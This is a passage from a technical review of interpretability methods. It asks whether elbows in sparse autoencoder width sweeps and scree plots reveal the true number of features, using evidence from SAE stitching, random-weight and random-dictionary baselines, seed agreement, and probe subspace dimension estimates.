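They sorted the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE by the highest cosine similarity between each one's direction and any direction in the 768-latent SAE. They called latents with a similarity of at most 0.7 novel and the rest reconstruction latents. Then they added the latents to the smaller SAE one at a time.

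| Kind of latent | Number | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a near-copy of an existing latent usually increases the error, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure", while the closest latents in the smaller SAE respond to words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with similarities of at most 0.35. The smaller SAE's error is clearly higher where the "make sure" latent is active.

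Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, but they can replace similar latents there. Bussmann and Leask linked each reconstruction latent to the ones it resembles and swapped whole groups. These swaps mostly lower L0, since a more specific latent can replace several general ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, repeated the procedure for each doubling from 768 to 12,288 latents. Every larger SAE contained both kinds of latent. The chord method on ordinary axes places the elbow at 12,288 latents, so the SAEs were already dividing old latents well before the elbow.

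SAEs with more than 12,288 latents also still contained new features. Bussmann and Leask built a hybrid SAE by going through their eight SAEs from narrowest to widest and adding each latent that had no close match among those already kept. The hybrid appears to have had 10,485 latents after the SAE with 12,288, and 40,214 after the one with 49,152. By these numbers, about 42% of the latents in the SAEs with 1,536 to 12,288 latents were novel, compared with about 40% in the next two sizes. The share of novel latents therefore barely changes at 12,288, where the elbow rule needs it to drop.

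These shares depend on the cut-off of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. A latent can also be novel without matching a feature that the model uses. But if autoencoders near the elbow had already captured all of the layer's features, the share should have dropped sharply at any reasonable cut-off.

#### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is when one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE splits into two in the next and eleven in the largest. We can't tell from the reconstruction error whether the model has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

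Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "animal" and another for "dog", and text about a dog activates both. Because every dog is an animal, training can add the animal direction to the dog latent, so that the animal latent can stay off whenever a dog appears. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, but the animal latent now misses dogs, which someone looking at the cats and horses it responds to would not suspect.

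Wider SAEs have more specific latents, so absorption has more chances to occur. He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption explain why their wider attention SAEs were less reliable, though they did not test this. Absorption can also get worse while reconstruction improves. When Koriagin and colleagues trained their 32k and 64k SAEs on more varied data, both explained variance and a standard measure of absorption went up.

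#### The argument against canonical units

Leask and colleagues use these results to argue that no width is the correct one. They define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its members breaks down into simpler parts). Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. To test whether a larger SAE's latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's decoder directions. The meta-SAE describes each latent as a sparse sum of simpler directions. A latent for Einstein decomposed into directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

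Many of these pieces resemble latents from smaller SAEs, so the larger SAE had partly combined simple properties into compound ones, like the "green circle" latents in the toy data on shapes and colours. SAEs miss features when they are small and merge them when they are large, and both problems occur across much of the range of widths. Leask and colleagues conclude that choosing a width is subjective, and advise trying several on the task at hand.

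The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE with a chosen width and sparsity, so one with different settings might break Einstein down differently. A readable breakdown also does not show that the language model handles Einstein as three separate things. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Another method might find such units if they do exist, but these results give little reason to expect them at the elbow of a width sweep.

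### Concepts that appear only at larger widths

Templeton and colleagues looked directly at which concepts narrower SAEs leave out. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appears in text similar to the training data. To decide whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they showed Claude the name, took the five most active latents, and had Claude describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

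Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not, but larger SAEs covered rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Counting only live latents matters because 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had only about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

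By this rule, a concept that appears once in every eight million tokens would probably have a latent only in the largest of the three SAEs. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents. The frequency threshold keeps falling as the SAE grows, with no sign across the three sizes of a width at which it stops.

The largest SAE was still far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in it for only about 60% of them. They also found that the two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

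Gaps like these barely affect reconstruction error, so a curve can look flat while thousands of concepts are still missing. Suppose an SAE lacks latents for 10,000 concepts, each present in one of every ten million tokens. Together they affect at most 0.1% of tokens. If the activations on those tokens are of ordinary size, failing to reconstruct them at all would lower explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points, less than any of the gains per doubling on Llama.

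An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching for a latent that responds only to New York City would not find one.

Rare concepts also need more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Koriagin and colleagues later found roughly this pattern on Llama. At 16k latents, an SAE needed between 20 and 40 million distinct activations to get within half a percentage point of the best explained variance, and this number about doubled with each doubling of the width. A sweep that uses the same small data set for every width therefore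 limits the wide SAEs most, and the concepts they miss are most likely to be rare ones.

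## Comparisons with untrained models and random dictionaries

Schubert knew that uniform noise has no groups, so he could tell that elbow detectors were failing on it. Researchers who sweep SAE widths on a real language model have no such check. The equivalent for SAEs is a null comparison, in which researchers train the same SAE on an untrained network, or give the SAE random directions, and see how much of the result remains. Several groups have done this at a single width, but testing the elbow rule requires doing it across a range of widths.

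### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
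- the same randomised model, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

The standard SAE had 32 active latents, an expansion factor of 64 and 100 million training tokens. By explained variance and most other measures, the three models with random weights were closer to the trained model than to the control, whose explained variance was often far lower. Scores for automatically written descriptions of the latents also did not distinguish trained models from random ones. The clearest difference was that latents in deeper layers of the trained model responded to more varied tokens, while most latents in the random models responded to only one token or a few.

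In an appendix, Heap and colleagues vary the width on the 160-million-parameter model, using expansion factors of 16, 32, 64 and 128, or 12,288 to 98,304 latents. They describe the results as stable over this range, with the model versions in the same order throughout. They plot the results but do not tabulate them or measure curvature.

So there is no sign that the width curves of trained and random models differ in shape, but the evidence that they match is weak. Four widths give only two values of the elbow statistic, and an elbow below 12,288 latents could not be detected. Short training may also have flattened the curves, as it did in the shortest runs by Koriagin and colleagues, which used a similar number of tokens.

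### Why random weights leave structure in place

A transformer with random weights is not structureless in the way that uniform noise is, because its input is still text. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why the structure survives. Suppose each input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz* + *ε*, where the columns of *D* are the directions, most entries of *z* are zero and *ε* is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

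$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

Although the directions have changed, *z* is the same, so each input contains the same items as before, and an SAE can still search for them.

Random networks may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues generated synthetic data with the Conjecture team's 2022 recipe and compared it with Gaussian noise. At a given explained variance, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the synthetic data than the noise. The difference was small after both had passed through a random two-layer network. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or mainly create it.

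Token embeddings show how the reconstruction curve of a randomised model could mislead someone counting features. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At the input of a fully randomised model, each token has one fixed random vector, so an SAE with one active latent per input could give every token its own latent. If the vectors are equally long and nearly perpendicular, and a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (roughly true of language), the unexplained variance is about 34% at 1,000 latents, 14% at 10,000, 4% at 32,000 and zero at 50,000.

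This curve ends at the size of the vocabulary, which is a real quantity, even though the model has learned nothing. On ordinary axes, the chord method would miss the vocabulary size and choose 16,000 if given widths that double from 1,000 to 64,000.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Another null comparison keeps the trained model and randomises the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment showed that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the features, built three such baselines for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, an expansion factor of 32.

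- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely settle what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the direction that the latent writes.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

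The table gives the explained variance at an L0 of 160 for two SAE designs.

| SAE | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.79 against 0.85. They suspect that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, when most directions were still close to where they had started, and it ended at 0.86.

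However, a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its initial direction can still turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to partly align it with a feature. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction *r*, and *f* is a feature direction perpendicular to it. The latent can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the region that any latent can reach. Their calculation makes exact matches very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out partial matches like this one.

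Their own tests with tighter limits suggest that the partial matches matter. Explained variance was 0.73 when directions had to keep a similarity of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.95, and 0.43 when directions were frozen. Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, the 0.95 limit, therefore recovered more than half of the explained variance lost by freezing.

These baselines show that an SAE can explain almost 80% of the variance without any latent closely matching a feature, so a high point on the reconstruction curve does not guarantee that the latents match features. Learned directions still had an advantage over random ones, with fully trained SAEs reconstructing significantly better in all 30 comparisons across two models. In tests of whether one latent could identify a concept and whether editing latents could change a fact, the advantage was significant in only 41 of 60 comparisons.

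A random dictionary can explain half the variance because the encoder can choose from so many directions. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, choosing 16 of 1,024 random directions for each place explained 78% of the variance in one data set, more than the 70% explained by the first 16 principal components. In a second data set, the random directions explained 54%, while trained SAEs explained about 92%.

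A wider random dictionary has more directions to choose from, so its error should also fall as the width grows, and the curve may bend even though the directions are untrained. Korznikov and colleagues used only one expansion factor, so they did not measure this curve. The Earth study varied the width of its trained SAEs, and going from 512 to 2,048 latents changed explained variance by less than one percentage point. It tested only one width in between, 1,024, so that is the only elbow a detector could have found.

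### Gaussian noise as a reference

Researchers had compared language models with noise before SAEs became common. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested whether activations are sparse sums of feature directions. They used sparse coding, which solves for the best latent values directly instead of training an encoder.

Counting the nonzero values overestimated the number of active features in the synthetic data, so the first measure instead divides the sum of the values by the size of a typical largest value. For example, an activation with values of 2, 2 and 1 has 2.5 active features if the typical largest value is 2. A second measure adds a penalty for reconstruction error. Both measures separated three sparse synthetic data sets from three that were not sparse. Token embeddings from several families of language models came out much sparser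 than standard Gaussian noise.

Standard Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, but embeddings do not, so some of this difference may come from ordinary correlations. Deng and colleagues also warn that data with far more features than dimensions starts to look Gaussian. A comparison with Gaussian noise could then miss real features because there are so many of them.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used a stricter reference, Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. In a late layer of SigLIP, a model that relates images to text, an SAE with 6,144 latents left 9.6% of the variance unexplained. An SAE of the same width trained on the noise left 10.6% unexplained, so the noise was almost as easy to reconstruct as the real activations.

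Li's SAEs trained on noise used 819 active latents on average, while those trained on real activations used 223. Li kept the sparsity penalty fixed, so L0 could vary. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs trained on noise would presumably have done much worse. A width sweep that uses noise as a reference therefore has to hold L0 constant across both data sources and widths.

### Agreement between seeds

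Random dictionaries also provide a baseline for testing whether two SAEs trained from different random starting values, or seeds, learn the same latents. If latents correspond to features in the model, both SAEs should find them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, whereas automatic descriptions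 did not.

Agreement can fall as reconstruction improves. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.86 to 0.90, but also increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. Removing unstable latents hardly changed explained variance, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

Some unstable latents represent real features, however, so they are not all surplus. In a synthetic test with 100 features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one shared plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs divided a similar plane in different ways. Counting only stable latents would have missed most of those 20.

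Li tested whether matched latents from different SAEs agree in function, instead of direction. He removed one latent's contribution from a vision model, separately removed that of its closest match in another SAE, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, and only one did when the second SAE had been trained on matched noise.

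Width also affected the results in Li's tests. At one layer of the vision model DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 latents but only 41% with 6,144. One could take this as evidence that the narrower SAE's width was closer to the true number of features. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues vary more across widths. The table shows the unstable share in three of their nine settings.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 | 65,536 |
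|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 22% | 16% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% | 10% | 47% |

The jump in the last row could mean that the layer has no more features to learn past some threshold above 32,768 latents, although on GPT-2 the unstable share fell as the width grew. The jump might also come from too little training, since a similar threshold disappeared when another researcher trained for longer.

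### A width threshold that disappeared

That result comes from Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Liu measured agreement with the mean max cosine similarity, this time between the latents of two SAEs. Comparing raw scores across widths is misleading because a larger random dictionary contains closer matches by chance. In 512 dimensions, two random dictionaries of 1,024 directions would score about 0.14, and two of 65,536 about 0.19.

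Liu therefore derived the score expected by chance, using the distribution of the largest of many inner products between random unit vectors. The prediction was within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Dividing a measured score by this baseline shows how far the agreement exceeds chance.

Liu first studied a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but at that point two SAEs agreed no more than random dictionaries would. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, so a researcher who stopped training when the loss flattened would have compared the dictionaries too early.

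The width sweep used layer 21 of Pythia-410M. Liu expressed each width as a multiple of the activations' effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions they use. With enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every ratio from 1.3 to 10. Only with less training had agreement seemed to depend on whether the ratio passed a threshold.

Liu's threshold is the nearest known case of a false threshold in SAE width, but it is not a spurious elbow. It appeared in the agreement between seeds, not in the reconstruction curve, and it came from too little training, not from data without features. Liu also showed that the threshold was false rather than using it to choose a width. The bend at 32k latents in the short Llama runs by Koriagin and colleagues is closer to a spurious elbow, because it was in the reconstruction curve, but they did not present it as a meaningful width.

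Liu's result affects how researchers should run a sweep. Training every SAE until its error stops improving may give a fair reconstruction curve, but the latents can still be far from converged. Training every SAE for the same number of epochs does not guarantee equal progress either. Koriagin and colleagues fit their results much better when they let the value of repeated data depend on the width.

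Measuring agreement early can also overstate it. When Liu reinitialised dead latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without this step.

Longer training does not remove all disagreement. In the main GPT-2 setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share fell, then levelled off near 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026) increased agreement throughout training for SAEs with 65K latents on Gemma 2 2B by tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction. Agreement at a given width therefore depends partly on the training method. No published result shows whether the jump on Pythia-160M would remain after longer training.

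### The direct test

No published study appears to have tested directly whether an elbow in an SAE's reconstruction curve reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random models at four widths but did not measure curvature. Li trained SAEs on covariance-matched noise, but at only one width per setting. Gao and colleagues compared how quickly error falls with width on GPT-2 small and on Gaussian noise, without a randomised model. A direct test would combine these comparisons in four steps:

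1. Collect activations from one layer of a trained model and from the same layer of a copy with randomised weights, using the same text. Generate Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of the trained model's activations.
2. Train TopK SAEs on all three sources, doubling the width from 1,024 to 131,072 latents. Use several values of L0 and several seeds, and continue until further training no longer changes the shape of the curve.
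3. At each width except the first and last, compute the elbow statistic (the ratio of successive savings, minus one) for doublings of the width.
4. Look for a width where the statistic rises above the rest of its own curve by more than it varies between seeds.

The statistic is useful here because it is constant for a power law with a floor, the form that Zaher and colleagues fitted to real SAEs. If the error at width *n* is *c* + *An*^(−α), going from *n* to 2*n* latents saves

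$$A\,n^{-\alpha}\left(1 - 2^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The floor *c* cancels, and each saving is 2^α times the next, so the statistic is 2^α − 1 at every width. A peak would then indicate a width where the curve departs from the power law, whereas a bend on log-log axes could come from the floor alone.

Raw values of the statistic are not comparable between sources, because their exponents differ. The exponents that Gao and colleagues measured, 0.26 for GPT-2 small and 0.04 for noise, give constants of 0.20 and 0.03, so real activations would look more sharply bent at every width even if neither curve had an elbow. The comparison should instead use the width at which the statistic peaks for each source.

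| Where a peak appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| In none of the three | Any elbow a detector reports comes from the range of widths or the choice of axes |
| In all three, at the same width | The SAE or its training, such as dead latents, or the number of dimensions |
| In the trained model and the noise | The covariance, such as a few directions with most of the variance |
| In the trained and randomised models | The text or the architecture, such as the frequencies of tokens |
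| In the trained model only | Something the model learned |

The last outcome would be the best evidence for the elbow rule, but the width at the peak still might not match the number of features, because a single circular feature of varying strength also produces a corner. A researcher would need to check that the peak stays at the same width when L0 changes, and run the same procedure on synthetic data with a known number of features. If the statistic doesn't peak at the right width on the synthetic data, a researcher could conclude little from the absence of a peak on a real model. The randomised model also needs its own matched noise, because randomising the weights changes the covariance.

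The basic test would require 216 SAEs, one for each combination of eight widths, three sources, three values of L0 and three seeds. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE with 73,728 latents. If that were the average, the test would take roughly 2,600 GPU-hours. Three seeds would be enough to detect only a large peak, but a corner sharp enough to justify choosing a width by eye should produce one.

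## Choosing the dimension of a probe subspace

Researchers use an SAE to look for features that nobody has named in advance. If they already have a property in mind, such as whether a statement is true, they can look for it directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe subspace consists of the directions a probe can use to predict the property. Choosing its dimension is like choosing the width of an SAE on a smaller scale, and researchers often look for the point where a curve flattens in both cases.

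### What a linear probe reads

A linear probe computes a score for each class, *w*ⱼ·*x* + *b*ⱼ, and predicts the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores affect the prediction. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this to prove that the prediction of a probe for *K* classes depends on at most *K* − 1 directions. For any model, a probe that separates true statements from false ones therefore uses one direction, and a probe for the ten digits uses at most nine.

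A model may represent a property along more directions than a probe uses. Researchers have tried to count all of these directions in three main ways: by the variance that principal components explain, by the accuracy of probes limited to fewer directions, and by removing directions until no probe can detect the property.

### Variance explained

The variance method keeps the smallest number of components that together explain a chosen share τ of the variance. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applies it to the weight vectors of probes for different aspects of harmfulness. With τ at 95%, one component was enough in every layer except the second to last, and the paper concludes that the harmfulness subspace is close to a single direction.

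The result was less clear for a second set of probes, trained after the original directions were removed from the activations. Their weight vectors needed more than one component in every layer to explain 95% of the variance, but only one to explain 84%. The paper calls this set low-rank as well. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a threshold of 98%. If four components explain 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the variance, the dimension is one at a threshold of 84%, two at 95% and three at 98%.

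Some researchers apply the method directly to activations, without labels. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pools activations from all tokens and layers of six language models. Thirty components explained 40% to 90% of the variance in spaces of about 5,000 dimensions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models use a low-dimensional subspace.

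A direction can have a large variance and still be irrelevant to the property. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses a language model's activations to predict brain activity in people listening to speech. Directions chosen for how well they predict this activity came close to the best result with only tens of dimensions (a mean of 20 in one data set), while it generally took hundreds of principal components to do as well.

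### Accuracy against rank

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) is a well-known example of stopping where accuracy levels off. It learns a linear map under which the distances between words match their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the probe improved as the rank of the map approached 64 and then stopped improving. Hewitt and Manning concluded, by its account, that the language model BERT encodes syntax in a fairly small subspace. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) found a similar plateau at a rank of about 64 or 128, out of 768 dimensions.

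Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Confidence Manifold* how many dimensions separate correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 language models. They used partial least squares, which picks directions in order of their covariance with the labels, and trained a probe on the first few. They measured the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. The AUC peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

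The peak probably marks the number of directions that Cho and colleagues' restricted probe could use well with the labels available, so more labels or a stronger penalty could move it. They interpret the fall after the peak as evidence that the extra directions carry only noise. But their ordinary probe, which uses all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 and penalizes large weights, reached 0.80, so extra directions evidently do not have to hurt performance.

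The peak is the number of components that partial least squares combines to build the probe's direction. It can't be the number of directions in the finished probe, because a probe for two classes has only one. Cho and colleagues estimated the dimension separately by looking for a few coordinates that would reverse the model's judgement when swapped between correct and incorrect answers. This gave an upper limit of five dimensions.

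The same limit on two-class probes weakens a claim in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026). *Beyond Fixed Directions* reports that a probe on a single direction distinguished reasoning tasks from factual recall as well as a probe on 1,024 dimensions, to four decimal places, and treats this as evidence against an encoding spread over several directions. But if the two kinds of task differ in length, topic and format, the difference between their average activations combines all three. A single direction can then match the full probe even though three separate properties contribute to it. The paper sensibly limits its claim to the 400 examples it studied.

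### Repeated removal

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove information, such as a person's gender, from a model's representations. The method trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use, and trains another classifier on what is left, repeating until no new classifier can beat chance. Others have since treated the number of removed directions as a measure of how many the model uses.

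In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) applied this procedure to six personas, such as one that uses emojis and one that sounds frustrated. They compared activations on 350 maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt the persona. The procedure removed fewer directions from Llama 3 8B than from Qwen2.5 7B before the classifiers did no better than chance.

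Such counts may overstate the dimension. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Null It Out* describes subspaces of "dozens to hundreds" of directions, and proves that the count can change when the model stores the same information in different coordinates.

Suppose a label depends only on whether a quantity *S* is positive, and *N* is unrelated noise with the same variance. If the model stores *S* and *N* as two separate numbers, the first probe learns the direction of *S*. Removing that direction leaves only *N*, so the count is one.

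Suppose the model stores *S* + *N* and *N* instead. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers *S*, so the first probe is again always right, and the procedure removes the direction (1, −1). The sum of the two numbers, *S* + 2*N*, remains and still predicts the label about 65% of the time. The procedure therefore removes a second direction and gives a count of two, although the label depends on a single quantity in both cases.

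Removing one direction would have been enough, because the averages of the two classes differ only in the first stored number, and deleting that number leaves *N*. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) explains why the usual classifier, a support vector machine, can miss such a direction. It sets its boundary by the points nearest the boundary, so removing the classifier's direction may leave the rest of the two classes well separated.

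In a larger test by Jin and colleagues, the target depended on two quantities in an eight-dimensional space. The dimension count was two when the coordinates were only rotated, but eight for all 200 stretched versions of the same data. Jin and colleagues do not dispute that a removed subspace can be useful. For example, Malik and ElSherief could weaken five of the six personas in Llama by scaling down the part of the activations inside their subspace. This result is evidence about the subspace's effect on the model, and the subspace can have that effect even if its dimension differs from the persona's.

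### Scree plots of noise

Scree plots can bend even when the data contain no structure. Suppose a researcher draws 400 samples of noise with unit variance in each of 100 independent dimensions. Every true eigenvalue is 1, so with unlimited data the plot would be flat. With *n* samples in *p* dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range over which the measured eigenvalues spread when both numbers are large:

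$$\left(1-\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

Here *p*/*n* is 0.25, so the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold spread. The same law gives their approximate values in sorted order.

| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2.2 |
| 10th | 1.8 |
| 20th | 1.5 |
| 50th | 0.9 |
| 90th | 0.4 |
| 100th | 0.3 |

The curve falls about three times as far over the first ten as over ten components in the middle, so a viewer could easily see an elbow near the left end. An old rule of thumb is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which would leave about 45 of the 100.

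The spread of the eigenvalues shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 samples, they would lie between 0.81 and 1.21. When there are fewer samples than dimensions, most eigenvalues are exactly zero. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effective rank of 57 to 63 in the 4,096-dimensional activations of a Llama model, and describes the remaining directions as semantically inert. The measurement used 200 prompts. If it took one activation vector from each, the vectors would span at most 200 dimensions, and at least 3,896 directions would have shown no variance regardless of what the model was doing.

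### Random walks

Data collected along a sequence can produce a much sharper false elbow. In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that in a long walk through a space with many dimensions, component *k* explains this share of the variance:

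$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The walk's first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Someone reading a scree plot would see one or two important directions, even if the steps went equally in all directions. This happens because points close together in time are also close together in space, so slow movement accounts for most of the variance. The walk's position follows half a cosine wave from start to finish along the first component and a full wave along the second.

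Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had found the same pattern while questioning claims that influenza evolves in a space of no more than about five dimensions. They simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions, fitted maps of 2 to 20 dimensions to 90% of the distances between points, and predicted the other 10%. Maps with more than two dimensions predicted no better. Testing on held-out data failed to reveal the walk's 100 dimensions, probably because the held-out distances came from the same walk as the rest.

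A different split, in which Moore and Ahmed found the components on the first half of a walk and measured the variance along them in the second half, worked: most of the first component's advantage disappeared. Averaging over short stretches of the second half brought the components close to equal.

Activations resemble a random walk most when they come from a few long documents. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 12%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a latent activates, the signal along its direction lasts longer in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

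Shuffling the tokens after collecting them doesn't help, because principal component analysis ignores their order. Taking one token from each of many unrelated documents would remove most of the problem.

The resemblance is only partial, since activations presumably do not drift without limit. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse walks in which each step pulls the point back toward the centre by a fixed fraction of its distance. If that fraction is 10%, their formula implies that the variance per component drops to half its highest value near the 34th component for 1,000 steps, and near the 67th for 2,000. Sampling twice as many tokens from such a sequence would therefore put the bend at about twice as many dimensions.

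This casts doubt on the inference in *Functional Subspace*. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, so the activations of successive layers also form a sort of walk. A single random walk would have about 98% of its variance in its first 30 components, more than the paper found in any of its six models. The comparison is rough because the paper pooled many tokens and rescaled every activation to the same length, but finding 40% to 90% of the variance in 30 components is not by itself evidence of a small subspace.

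### Comparisons with chance

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the visual search for an elbow with a comparison against noise:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Shuffle each dimension's values separately across the samples. This keeps the variance of every dimension but breaks the correlations between them.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle many times.
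4. Starting from the largest, keep components for as long as the real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same position.

For 400 samples of noise in 100 dimensions, the first component would have to exceed about 2.3, so the procedure would usually keep none. But it doesn't protect against random walks, because the shuffle also destroys the correlation between neighbouring points, and the walk's first component would easily pass. Such data need a reference that preserves the correlation over time, or the split that Moore and Ahmed used.

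Parallel analysis finds correlated directions but can't show which relate to the property. Shuffling the labels can do both. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues used this method in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) to study arithmetic in three language models. For a concept such as the last digit of an answer, they averaged the activations for each value and found the directions along which the averages differed most. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times, repeated the calculation each time, and kept the leading directions along which the differences exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled results.

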